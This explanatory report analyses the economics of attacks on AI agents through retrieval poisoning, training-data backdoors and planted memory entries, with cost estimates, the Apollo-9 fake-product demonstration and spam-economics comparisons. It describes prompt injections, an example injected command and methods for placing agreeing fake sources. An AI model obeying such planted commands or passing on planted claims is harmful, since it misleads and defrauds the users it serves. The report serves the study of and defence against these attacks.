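# The economics of corrupting what AI agents read: the costs of attack, the costs of defence and who pays

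## What agents read and how to compare the costs of attack and defence

An AI agent is a system, built on a large language model, that reads outside material and then acts for a user, for example by buying a ticket, installing software or writing code. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and chooses what it may read. Much of that material comes from strangers, since almost anyone can put up a web page, post a review or send an email. Some of them practise generative engine optimization (GEO), which means shaping web content so that AI systems cite or recommend a client, and which ranges from honest marketing to fraud. Planted content is material that someone publishes to change what agents say or do, against the interest of their users.

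Generative AI has made such material nearly free to write, while checking it still takes time and money. But corrupting what agents read is profitable only if the attacker can also get the material in front of them, it changes what they do, and that change earns the attacker something.

### Three routes into an agent

Retrieval is the step in which a system searches for documents during a task and gives them to the model. The agent writes a search query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short extracts. The agent opens some of the pages, and their text is added to the user's request in the model's context window, the text that the model processes at once.

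A single false page at the top of the search results can sharply reduce an agent's accuracy. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs containing a total of 15,476 articles about invented subjects that no model could know from memory. They then put one false article at the top of the results for the first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available and the agent had up to 100 rounds in which to search and read. Agents rarely searched further when their sources conflicted. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a real attacker might not be able to get a false article to the top of the results.

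Corrupting an agent through its training data takes longer. Developers collect text from the web, often through public archives such as Common Crawl, and filter it. They then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts that text well. A planted page that gets through the filter affects the weights, and an operator cannot remove that effect by blocking the page.

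An attacker can corrupt a model with very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 planted documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. But the planted effect was gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from harmful advice such as recommending the wrong mortgage. Alber and colleagues tested something closer to harmful advice by planting false medical text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when this text made up 0.001% of a training set, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

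A page in an archive may still never reach a model. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, traces the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites. Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Yet an older Russian operation had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, and DFRLab could not get a large Meta model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab probably goes too far in calling full retraining the only cure once harmful text is in the weights, since Souly and colleagues saw one planted behaviour fade slowly under further training on clean text. Both full retraining and further training cost far more than blocking a domain at retrieval.

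The third route is stored memory. Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation and load them into later ones, so an entry planted by a stranger looks like the user's own wish. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to plant such entries, from 31 companies, all real businesses. The attempts usually relied on a "Summarize with AI" button that sent the assistant a request for a summary along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate the buttons, so an attempt costs next to nothing. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. The method appeals to attackers because one click can affect the answers to every later question on the subject until the user finds and deletes the entry.

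### Commands and claims

An attacker can use any of these routes to send either commands or claims. A prompt injection is planted content containing commands that the agent obeys as if they came from its user. A content attack misleads the agent with false or slanted claims and contains no commands.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, illustrates the difference with two airline offers. Both advertise tickets for £100, but the first includes an instruction to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones, while the second includes a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter that looks for commands can flag the first offer, but the second contains no command. If the seller will honour the refund, the agent should take the second offer. If not, the offer is an attack, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases. Defences that stop retrieved text from altering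 the agent's plan do not help either, because the agent is still following the user's request when it buys the ticket that looks cheapest.

Writing style is a weak guide to which passages will mislead an agent. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), relevant false passages lowered single agents' accuracy by 20 to 44 points, while rewriting a falsehood in another style changed the odds of an error by at most about a third. Accurate documents can also mislead agents. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents accurate documents that answered a related but different question. A checker that tested each sentence for truth would have passed all of these documents, yet the agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3.

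The two kinds of attack are also getting harder to tell apart. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and distinguishing them from ordinary text becomes as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI therefore limits what a deceived agent can do, for instance by asking the user before private information leaves the conversation. This works less well against content attacks, where the harmful act may be the purchase the user asked for.

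To see how often models pass such claims on, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models, the newest from mid-2025, 60 misleading documents on subjects from finance to charity. Each model had to decide whether a document belonged in a summary for the user. The models let through between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. When Schlichtkrull added a sentence refuting the document and a critical note on its source, eight models let through none and the worst let through 31.7%. The models were given the refutation and the note, so the result shows that they can use such checks but not what the checks cost to produce. The score also counts only misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

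Newer models vary widely in how well they resist planted pages. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, added such pages to the search results of 13 models and counted how often the final answer recommended the attacker's product. Commands hidden in a page succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, while three pages that agreed with one another and seemed to come from unconnected sources succeeded in 24.8%. On Gemini-3-Flash, the researchers hid a command and a false claim in the same invisible parts of the same page. The command worked 2.3% of the time and the claim 18.2%. Developers seem to have trained models well against commands planted in pages, but much less evenly against false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test, but in a side test on software add-ons it denied that a genuine product existed or was safe in 8 of 10 cases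 with no attack.

*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers a wider range of hostile content and sorts it into six classes by the part of an agent's operation that it targets. Content injection traps target perception by placing commands in parts of a page that software parses but people never see. Semantic manipulation traps distort reasoning through slanted wording and framing. Cognitive state traps corrupt memory and the document stores from which an agent retrieves. Behavioural control traps use explicit commands to take over an agent's actions, for example to leak private data. Systemic traps exploit the way many similar agents react to one signal, and human-in-the-loop traps turn the agent against the person who supervises it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* reports that Franklin wrote on X that every type has a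 documented proof of concept, though the paper itself describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. Most prompt injections belong under content injection or behavioural control. Content attacks belong under semantic manipulation or, when they poison a document store, under cognitive state.

### The attacker's profit

Whether a campaign pays comes down to a short sum:

profit = q × p × V − n × c − F

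Here q is the number of agent tasks exposed to the planted items, p is the chance that exposure changes the agent's action, and V is the attacker's gain per changed action. The attacker plants n items at a cost of c each, and also has fixed costs F, such as a website or a payment account, that do not depend on n. The cost per item is the sum of the making cost, for writing the item, and the placement cost, for publishing it where agents will find and use it.

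Suppose a seller of a worthless password manager earns $30 a sale. The seller plants three pages that appear to be independent, which cost $1 each to write and $39 each to place, and spends $2,000 on a shop and a payment account, for a total of $2,120. Agents encounter the pages in 1,000 tasks over the pages' lifetime. If p is 24.8%, the average that Chen and colleagues found for this kind of attack, the seller takes in $7,440 and makes a profit of $5,320. If p is 2.3%, as it was for GPT-5.4-mini, the seller takes in $690 and loses $1,430. The seller breaks even if p is about 7.1%.

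The favourable case may overstate the attacker's return, because Chen and colleagues measured recommendations, not sales. If only one user in four follows the recommendation, p drops to 6.2% and the seller loses $260.

The price of writing hardly matters in this example, because a copywriter at $50 a page would have cut the $5,320 profit by only $147. It matters more when n runs to thousands, as with fake reviews.

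The terms also depend on one another. On Gemini-3-Flash, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed and 77% with three, while extra copies of a single source added nothing. At the prices above, and if every recommendation led to a sale, the third page would bring in another $6,600 for $40. A defence has to change at least one term substantially. A more robust model lowers p, a publishing fee raises c, and a payment company that closes the seller's account cuts V or raises F.

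### Three measures of asymmetry

Chen and colleagues call the cost asymmetry structural because the attacker pays for a few coordinated pages, while the defender has to verify sources on every query. But "asymmetry" can refer to at least three ratios, and one can change without the others changing.

The narrowest ratio divides a single item's checking cost, which is the cost to a reader of establishing whether it is reliable, by its making cost. A broader ratio divides everything defenders spend by everything attackers spend. The externality ratio, which economists have applied to email spam, divides the losses an activity imposes on others by the gains to those who carry it out.

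In a hypothetical marketplace, dishonest sellers post 50,000 fake reviews. Each costs one cent to write and $1.99 to place, so the attack costs $100,000. Checking a review costs $4. If the marketplace checks 5,000 reviews, for $20,000, buyers still lose $280,000 on bad goods and the dishonest sellers take in $150,000. If it checks none, buyers lose $600,000 and the sellers take in $200,000.

| Measure | Marketplace checks 5,000 reviews | Marketplace checks none |
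|---|---|---|
| Checking cost ÷ making cost, per review | $4 ÷ $0.01 = 400 | $4 ÷ $0.01 = 400 |
| Total defence spending ÷ total attack spending | $20,000 ÷ $100,000 = 0.2 | $0 ÷ $100,000 = 0 |
| Externality ratio | $300,000 ÷ $150,000 = 2 | $600,000 ÷ $200,000 = 3 |

The per-item ratio of 400 overstates the defence's disadvantage. The marketplace spends only a fifth of what the attackers spend, because it checks one review in ten and the attackers spend almost all their money on placement. Including placement in the denominator lowers the per-item ratio from 400 to 2. The spending ratio can also mislead. It falls to zero, which looks like the best possible result for the defence, in the version where the marketplace stops paying for checks and buyers lose more than twice as much.

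## What it costs to plant content that an agent will use

The hypothetical marketplace priced a fake review at one cent to write and $1.99 to place. Real campaigns divide their costs in a similar way, and the total also depends on how many items it takes to change an agent's answer. Language models have cut the cost of producing an article to a few cents. They have reduced the cost of placement much less, because a model cannot generate an account in good standing, a domain with a history or space on someone else's website.

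Once a page is published, a search engine still has to index it, rank it above rival pages and keep it there. On a subject that nobody else has written about, a page gets a high rank at no extra cost. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed this with an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Google and ChatGPT repeated the ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes and that search interest in the subject was flat.

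Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with her own article, and failed. Germain attributes this to the several pages that already carried his version, including his BBC article saying that it was false. Her article probably cost about as much to write as his original, but it had to displace an established answer. Each was a single attempt on a silly subject, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to compete with real products.

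### The Apollo-9 wristband

China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, staged a more commercial test for its consumer rights programme of 15 March 2026. Huanqiu published the broadcaster's text as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and typed in the details of a nonexistent smart wristband, the Apollo-9. Its specifications were deliberately absurd, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten articles, with invented customer feedback and a forged rating that placed the wristband first in its industry. It then posted two of them through accounts the insider had prepared on self-publishing platforms.

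Two hours later the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9. The model relied on a single article posted that morning. It repeated the invented specifications and concluded that the wristband suited older users and people who care about their health.

That question named the product, so no honest page could have competed to answer it. A shopper who has never heard of the Apollo-9 would ask something broader. For the second test, the insider posted 11 more articles over three days: eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a user's review. The insider explained that models compare sources, so the planted ones should be numerous and describe the product from different angles. Chen and colleagues' experiments support that advice, since distinct sources that agreed worked much better than copies of one source. The insider then asked for a smart health wristband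 recommendation without naming a product. Two models placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations.

The second result matters more, because it took at most 13 posted articles to put a fictional product into a category full of real ones. But CCTV did not name the models or say how many the insider asked, so the success rate could be two out of two or two out of ten. The demonstration also had no buyers.

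Some later reports make the attack look faster than it was. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, writes that two models began recommending the wristband within hours of more than a dozen uploads, but this merges the two tests. According to the text in Huanqiu, one model described the product after two hours, and two models recommended it after three days and 11 more articles. Cheng also reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said the core reasoning of its Qwen model was not affected. Alibaba's reply is compatible with CCTV's result, because planted pages can mislead a model whose reasoning works.

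The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still received the false recommendation a day after the broadcast that exposed it, but that most chatbots have since changed their answers to say the product is not real. It took a prime-time programme on national television to prompt that correction, and most fake products will never get such attention.

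### What the market charges

Sellers offer this service openly in China. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, puts the price of three months of GEO on shopping sites such as Taobao and JD.com at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one provider quoted 3,600 yuan for a single keyword. The provider promised that the client's name would appear in several models' recommendation lists within seven working days. Some customers are presumably honest businesses.

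Publishing the content costs extra. The operator of the Liqing program told CCTV that websites charge dozens of yuan to publish an article and that a site may publish several hundred articles a day.

Influencing the answers investors get from models costs more. Caixin Global, in an AI-generated summary of its own reporting, puts the price of shaping models' answers about a company's earnings at roughly 50,000 yuan (about $7,250) per quarter. Vendors check what answers investors already get, write material that favours the client's account and post it where the models search. Some clients also pay to plant damaging material about competitors. The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a model about the earnings will see the client's version, but this is a sales promise and may be exaggerated.

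From these prices we can estimate what the Apollo-9 campaign would cost as a business. A provider named Wang told CCTV that AI systems change their algorithms every week and that a client's position slips unless the provider keeps posting. Wang has a reason to say this because he earns money from repeat orders, but search rankings do change. Suppose the attacker posts 11 new articles a week, as many as in the second test, for 13 weeks, or 143 articles in total. If "dozens of yuan" means 30 to 90 yuan an article, placing them costs 4,290 to 12,870 yuan, or about $620 to $1,870. The table compares the cost of writing them with software, at five cents an article, and with the copywriter from the password manager example, at $50 a page.

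| Estimated cost of a three-month campaign | Software writes | Copywriter writes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 143 articles | $7 | $7,150 |
| Placing 143 articles | $620–$1,870 | $620–$1,870 |
| Total | $627–$1,877 | $7,770–$9,020 |
| Share of total spent on writing | 0.4–1.1% | 79–92% |

The estimate leaves out staff time, accounts and the GEO program itself. The totals in the software column are near the lower end of the market's range, roughly as expected if agencies add labour and profit. The estimate depends most on the assumption of weekly posting. A seller who posted the 13 articles only once would pay $57 to $170 for placement.

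On these numbers, generative AI cut the cost of a campaign by at least 79%, and nearly all of the remaining cost is placement. Doubling the publication fee would therefore almost double the cost of the campaign, while even free writing wouldn't change the attacker's plans. The fee may rise even without regulation, because when writing costs almost nothing, buyers want more space to publish in and sites can charge more for it. Liqing's operator said that publishing sites made hardly any profit until GEO firms began to buy space on them.

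Free platforms keep that price down. The China Media Project cites a Chinese newspaper's finding that the most vulnerable models draw heavily on Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu's Baijiahao, where almost anyone can post. A company can also use its own website. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a post in which a company ranked itself first. Placing such a post costs the company nothing beyond the website it already has. An attacker has to pay for placement when it needs several sources that look independent, or when honest pages already fill the results.

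### How many pages retrieval takes

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer from a fixed database in a single search. Such a system compares the question with every stored text and passes the closest few to the model. An attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the database. Each text has to be similar enough to the question for the search to return it, and it has to lead the model to the false answer.

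Planting five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean texts was enough to produce the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The attacker could not see the database, the search component or the model. A large database gives little protection because a planted text competes only with the clean texts closest to the same question, which may be few. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than existing attacks.

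Both experiments leave out most of the attacker's costs. The researchers put their texts straight into the database, so placement cost nothing, and they knew the questions in advance. The number of texts needed also grows with the number of questions, so at five per question, corrupting the answers to 1,000 questions takes 5,000 texts.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* uses a system that is more like current agents because it searches repeatedly and can look for confirmation. The researchers tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose answers take several searches to find. For each question they had a plausible wrong answer, taken from other models' mistakes, and a page written to support it.

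In the controlled version, the researchers inserted the page directly into the agents' search results. The agents then gave the planted answer to about 80% of queries, and it made little difference whether the page appeared in the first search or the fifth. Accuracy fell from just over 20% to almost zero. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence in their answers, even when they had found nothing to support the page.

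In the more realistic version, the agent had to find the page among more than 100,000 clean documents. With one planted page per question, the larger model gave the attacker's answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. The gap between 80% and 22.9% gives a rough idea of what placement is worth. If a page works equally well whenever an agent reads it, the agent would have read it in only about 29% of the tasks, and the attacker's spending on writing and publishing the page would have been wasted in the rest.

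An attacker who knows the question in advance spends much less per corrupted answer. Salesforce also tested an attacker who knew only some of the facts that a question might mention. This attacker used three pages per question, 1,923 in all, and the larger model gave the planted answer 18.5% of the time. That is about 16 pages for each corrupted answer, compared with about four when each page fitted its question exactly. At 60 yuan per page, each corrupted answer costs roughly $141 instead of $38, and many users may go on to receive it.

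These results probably overstate the danger for ordinary questions. Without any attack, the larger model answered only about one question in five correctly, so in most tasks the planted page did not have to displace a correct answer. Salesforce used a simple keyword search without the spam filtering of a commercial search engine. It also sells protection for agents and promotes it in the same post. But it counted only answers that exactly matched the planted one, so it may have missed some successful attacks.

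An attacker who has reached the search results still has to decide how many of them to fill. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) intercepted search tool output before it reached five agents and falsified one, three or five of every ten passages. The agents then judged whether claims from a fact-checking dataset were true. The researchers counted confident wrong verdicts and set aside cases where an agent declined to answer.

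| False passages out of ten | Wrong verdicts, average of five older agents |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| One | 40.2% |
| Three | 55.8% |
| Five | 57.9% |

The first false passage added 32 percentage points, the next two added 16 between them and the last two added only 2. An attacker facing these agents has little reason to pay for a majority of the results. But Chen and colleagues found that a third agreeing source still added 22 points on Gemini-3-Flash. Getting a model to recommend an unfamiliar product may take more agreeing sources than getting it to misjudge a claim.

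The five agents included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the test on newer models with five false passages out of ten, the average fell to 42.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at 26.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst at 52.4%. They did not repeat the one-passage test, so an attacker may need to buy more pages to succeed against newer models.

Persuasive writing costs no more either. In the older group, false passages in the plain style of a news agency, which a language model can write at no extra charge, misled agents 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal prose full of citations and 36.9% for rumour.

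Planted material can also waste an agent's effort without convincing it of anything. Zhan and colleagues added fake academic papers that cited one another. The newer models followed these citations in 72.7% of runs on average, which used up 35.9% of their steps. This raises the operator's bill, but an attacker would need a reason to do that, such as slowing down a competitor.

### Training data and the 250 documents

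Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that placing content in training data could once be very cheap. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded the images separately. When the owner of a listed domain stopped paying for it, anyone could buy it and choose what later developers would download. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of a dataset cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is about 40,800 images at around 0.15 cents each. The cost was so low because the original owner's reputation had already got the address onto the list.

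The researchers tested whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying expired domains, serving no images from them and logging the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. In a simulation, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

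They also found that a false edit to Wikipedia can end up in text training data even if volunteers remove it from the site minutes later. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and each snapshot keeps any false edit that was live when it was taken.

Six of the ten datasets have since adopted checks that compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared came without such fingerprints.

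The best-known result on training data comes from Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They trained 72 models, with three runs of each combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of planted documents. Planting 250 documents taught the models only to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and without the phrase they wrote normally. In smaller experiments, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also taught models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, by corrupting fine-tuning, a later stage of training.

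None of these experiments gave a model a false belief. A trigger phrase is rare, so the clean training text hardly ever contradicts what the model learns about it. Every accurate page about a well-known company contradicts a false claim on the same subject, so planting such a claim probably takes far more documents. Press accounts often blur this distinction. Caixin Global's summary, for example, cites the study as evidence that 250 documents can "skew" a model's outputs, in a piece about companies that shape what investors hear. A reader could easily conclude that 250 articles would change what a model says about a company's earnings. Souly and colleagues leave open how many documents a more complex behaviour would take, and they did not test whether the planted behaviour survives the safety training that developers normally apply before release.

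An attacker's main problem is getting documents into a developer's dataset, rather than producing enough of them. Software can write 250 articles for about $12, and publishing them at Chinese prices would cost roughly $1,100 to $3,300. But paying to publish a page doesn't guarantee that a developer will collect it or that the developer's filter will let it through. Anthropic also writes, in its account of the study, that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get material into the dataset, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer.

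### Stored memory

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates an attack on an assistant's memory into three stages, all of which must succeed. The assistant must first save something from the planted item, although it may shorten or reword it. A later question must then retrieve that entry, and the entry must change what the assistant does. If the chances were 95%, 50% and 80%, for example, the attack would work 38% of the time. A high success rate at one stage is therefore a poor guide to the attacker's return.

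Getting an assistant to save false content seems to be easier than completing the whole attack. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false facts about users through outside material such as documents and web pages. Assistants stored them up to 99.8% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6, and the entries could resurface in several later conversations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports a lower average success rate for the whole attack, 50.46% across two agents. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection do not solve the problem, partly because agents retrieve stored entries without verifying where they came from.

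*MemPoison* (2026) found that a planted entry loses only part of its effect as a user's history grows. The paper tested two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with histories of 50, 200 and 500 records. Going from 50 to 500 records lowered the corruption rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, to between 39% and 44%. A different retrieval method brought it down to about 21%. Only about a tenth of the other records were in the same subject area as the planted one, so a user with a long history on that subject might be safer.

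TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes how such an entry could make money. In a scenario from the security company Forcepoint, an assistant reads a page about travel disruption and saves the false claim that a certain firm is the official provider of emergency bookings. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that firm. The attacker has paid for only one page to reach a customer who urgently needs a booking. TechRadar also cautions that some of the high success rates in earlier research came from idealised conditions.

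Each user's assistant has a separate memory. One page can plant entries in thousands of them, but each assistant has to read the page first, so the attacker pays for visits or clicks. A company that already has visitors pays almost nothing, which may be why all 31 companies in Microsoft's sample were real businesses. If a website removes a false article, assistants that saved its claim still have it, although agents that search the web stop finding it.

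### Cost, delay, reach and durability

The costs below are estimates from the prices and assumptions above.

| | Retrieval | Training data | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $630–$1,880 for three months on one kind of product; close to zero on an empty subject | About $1,100–$3,300 to write and publish 250 documents, with no assurance that a developer will use them | Close to zero per attempt for a site with visitors; otherwise the price of attracting them |
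| Delay | Hours to days | Usually months, until a developer trains and releases a new model | Storage is immediate; the effect waits for a related question |
| Reach | Everyone who asks a matching question while the pages rank well | Potentially every user of the model, but only prompts with the trigger in the 250-document study | One user per stored entry, across many later conversations |
| Durability | Uncertain without new articles; ends when the search engine drops the pages | Possibly the life of the model, though later training may weaken the effect | Until the user or operator deletes the entry |

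Retrieval also gives the attacker quick feedback. The Apollo-9 insider could query a model after two hours to see whether the first article had worked, then add more until the wristband appeared in answers to a general question. Someone who plants training data waits months for a result, and if nothing happens, they cannot tell whether the filter removed the documents, accurate text outweighed them or later training erased their effect. An attacker who targets assistants' memory can experiment on their own account but cannot see what other people's assistants have saved.

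A seller who needs customers this quarter will therefore usually plant content for agents to retrieve, which is the service the Chinese GEO firms sell. Planting content in training data makes more sense for a government or political movement that can publish for years without needing a sale.

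## What attackers earn, and why many possible attacks do not pay

A seller who gets a fake product into an agent's answer earns money only if the user or the agent pays and the seller keeps the payment after complaints arrive. These steps are harder to measure than the price of a web page, because criminals rarely disclose their finances. The most detailed measurement comes from email spam, where researchers followed a criminal campaign from the machine that sent the emails to the online shopping cart.

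### 350 million emails and 28 sales

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often spam leads to a purchase. Until then people mostly guessed, and one IBM employee said that spam from a single network, Storm, brought in "millions and millions of dollars every day". Storm was a botnet, a large group of ordinary computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely. Computers called workers sent the emails, and others called proxies passed them orders from the criminals' servers. Each order contained a message template, a list of addresses and the links to insert.

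The researchers set up eight infected machines of their own to act as proxies. When instructions to send emails passed through the proxies, the researchers replaced the link to the criminals' online pharmacy with a link to a harmless copy. The worker machines then sent the emails they would have sent anyway, and people who clicked arrived at the copy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but the site showed an error message when they tried to pay. The researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale and excluded visits from automated crawlers.

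| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the workers' lists | 347,590,389 | |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website by people | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.27% |

Spam filters probably explain much of the loss between the mail server and the website. The researchers could not count how many emails reached inboxes overall, but they had added test accounts to the address lists. For those accounts, Gmail delivered about one in 15,000 pharmacy emails to the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000 and Hotmail none.

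The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million emails. On the open market, sending cost a little under $80 per million, so a customer who bought delivery for the whole campaign would have paid more than $25,000. Online pharmacies paid their advertisers commissions of around 40% to 50%, so that customer would probably have kept only about half of the sales revenue, or roughly $1,400. Kanich and colleagues conclude that buying delivery would make sense only at a twentieth of the price. Chance matters with so few sales, but even 40 would have left the customer with a heavy loss.

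Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, which suggests that someone was making money. The researchers think the botnet's owners ran the pharmacy campaign for their own profit, because it used almost the same mix of addresses as the campaign that spread the infection, which only the owners could have run. Smaller campaigns on the network did not share this pattern, and paying customers may have run them. Sending spam cost the owners little beyond wages for, the researchers guess, two or three good programmers.

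The eight proxies reached only about 1.5% of the network. Scaled up to the whole network, the pharmacy campaign would bring in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously, before the pharmacy took its share. That is decent revenue for a small group, but far less than millions of dollars a day. The researchers also infer that profit margins were thin enough for a new defence to hurt the business.

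"Spamalytics" warns strongly against applying its conversion rates to other campaigns, and the rates certainly do not carry over to AI agents. Its more useful finding is that a spam campaign could make money for the owners of the Storm botnet even if a customer paying the market price to send it would lose heavily. A company that plants content on websites it already owns is in a similar position to Storm's owners.

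### Why most possible attacks never happen

Many attacks would work on some victims but, unlike spam, are rarely attempted. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from a puzzle about passwords. In one survey, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and 90% reused passwords across accounts. Yet estimates put the share of users who have an account hijacked in a given year below 5%.

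Security advice often assumes that a person is only as safe as their weakest point. That holds when a determined attacker studies one victim, but two billion internet users cannot each have such an attacker. Someone who attacks a crowd has to choose one method, use it on everyone and make money on average. In simplified form, Florêncio and Herley write the condition for profit as:

(1 − s) × (sum of each person's chance of falling for it × the gain from that person) > cost of attacking everyone

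Here s is the chance that somebody else, such as a bank, stops the fraud after the victim has fallen for it.

They apply the condition to a bank account that holds $100 and has the owner's dog's name as its password. Suppose that 1% of people choose such a password, that software can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in a million. If 100 attackers try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each earns an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. The careless owner escapes because too few other people are careless in the same way for the attack to pay. The percentages are invented, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

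An attacker could try to pick out the profitable targets. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) calculates how reliable a visible sign of profitability would have to be. Let d be the fraction of people who would be profitable victims and T the fraction of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When profitable victims are rare, the sign must be at least T/d times as common among them as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign must be at least 500 times as common among profitable victims. By comparison, after decades of research, a mammogram gives a positive result only about 14.5 times as often in women who have cancer as in women who don't.

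Attackers who gain access also struggle to make money from it. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", a person who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can recall. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley thinks this is why stolen bank credentials reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts. He also cites an estimate that a botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

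Some of the costs in these arguments were for human labour, and language models have cut those. Florêncio and Herley call it clearly impractical for a thief to read through a thousand hacked Facebook accounts for hints about bank usernames, but a model can do that for a few dollars. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes attacks whose total cost barely grows with the number of victims from attacks that take work on each victim. Cheap personalised text moves some scams from the second group towards the first, but it doesn't help a thief who is limited by a shortage of money mules.

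### When the reader is an agent

Attackers who plant content largely avoid having to search for victims, because the victims find the content themselves. Someone who asks an agent for a password manager has already shown an interest in buying one, whereas a spammer has to write to millions of people who have shown no such interest.

Agents may also act on what they are shown more often than people do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, three agreeing pages got the attacker's product recommended in 24.8% of cases, while only 0.27% of the people who visited the spam pharmacy tried to buy anything. These figures are not directly comparable, because a recommendation brings in no money until somebody acts on it. In the earlier password manager example, the seller spends $2,120 and earns $30 a sale. The seller needs about 285 exposed tasks to break even if the agent makes the purchase itself, but about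 1,140 if the agent only recommends the product and one in four users who get the recommendation buys it.

Attackers also gain when purchases happen quickly. In the spam experiment, a tenth of the clicks came between a week and a month after the email, so a spammer who wanted all the revenue had to keep a website running for weeks while others tried to shut it down. An agent that buys as soon as it has read the page removes that delay. But payments can still be reversed. If a card company refunds half of the purchases, the seller needs 570 tasks instead of 285, not counting any penalties.

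The assumption that targets are diverse fits agents worst. People are careless in many different ways, so a trick that exploits one kind of carelessness works on few of them, but millions of agents run on a handful of models. Suppose one trick works on 1% of people, and another works 20% of the time on a model that handles half of all shopping tasks. In a million purchases, the first could succeed 10,000 times and the second 100,000 times.

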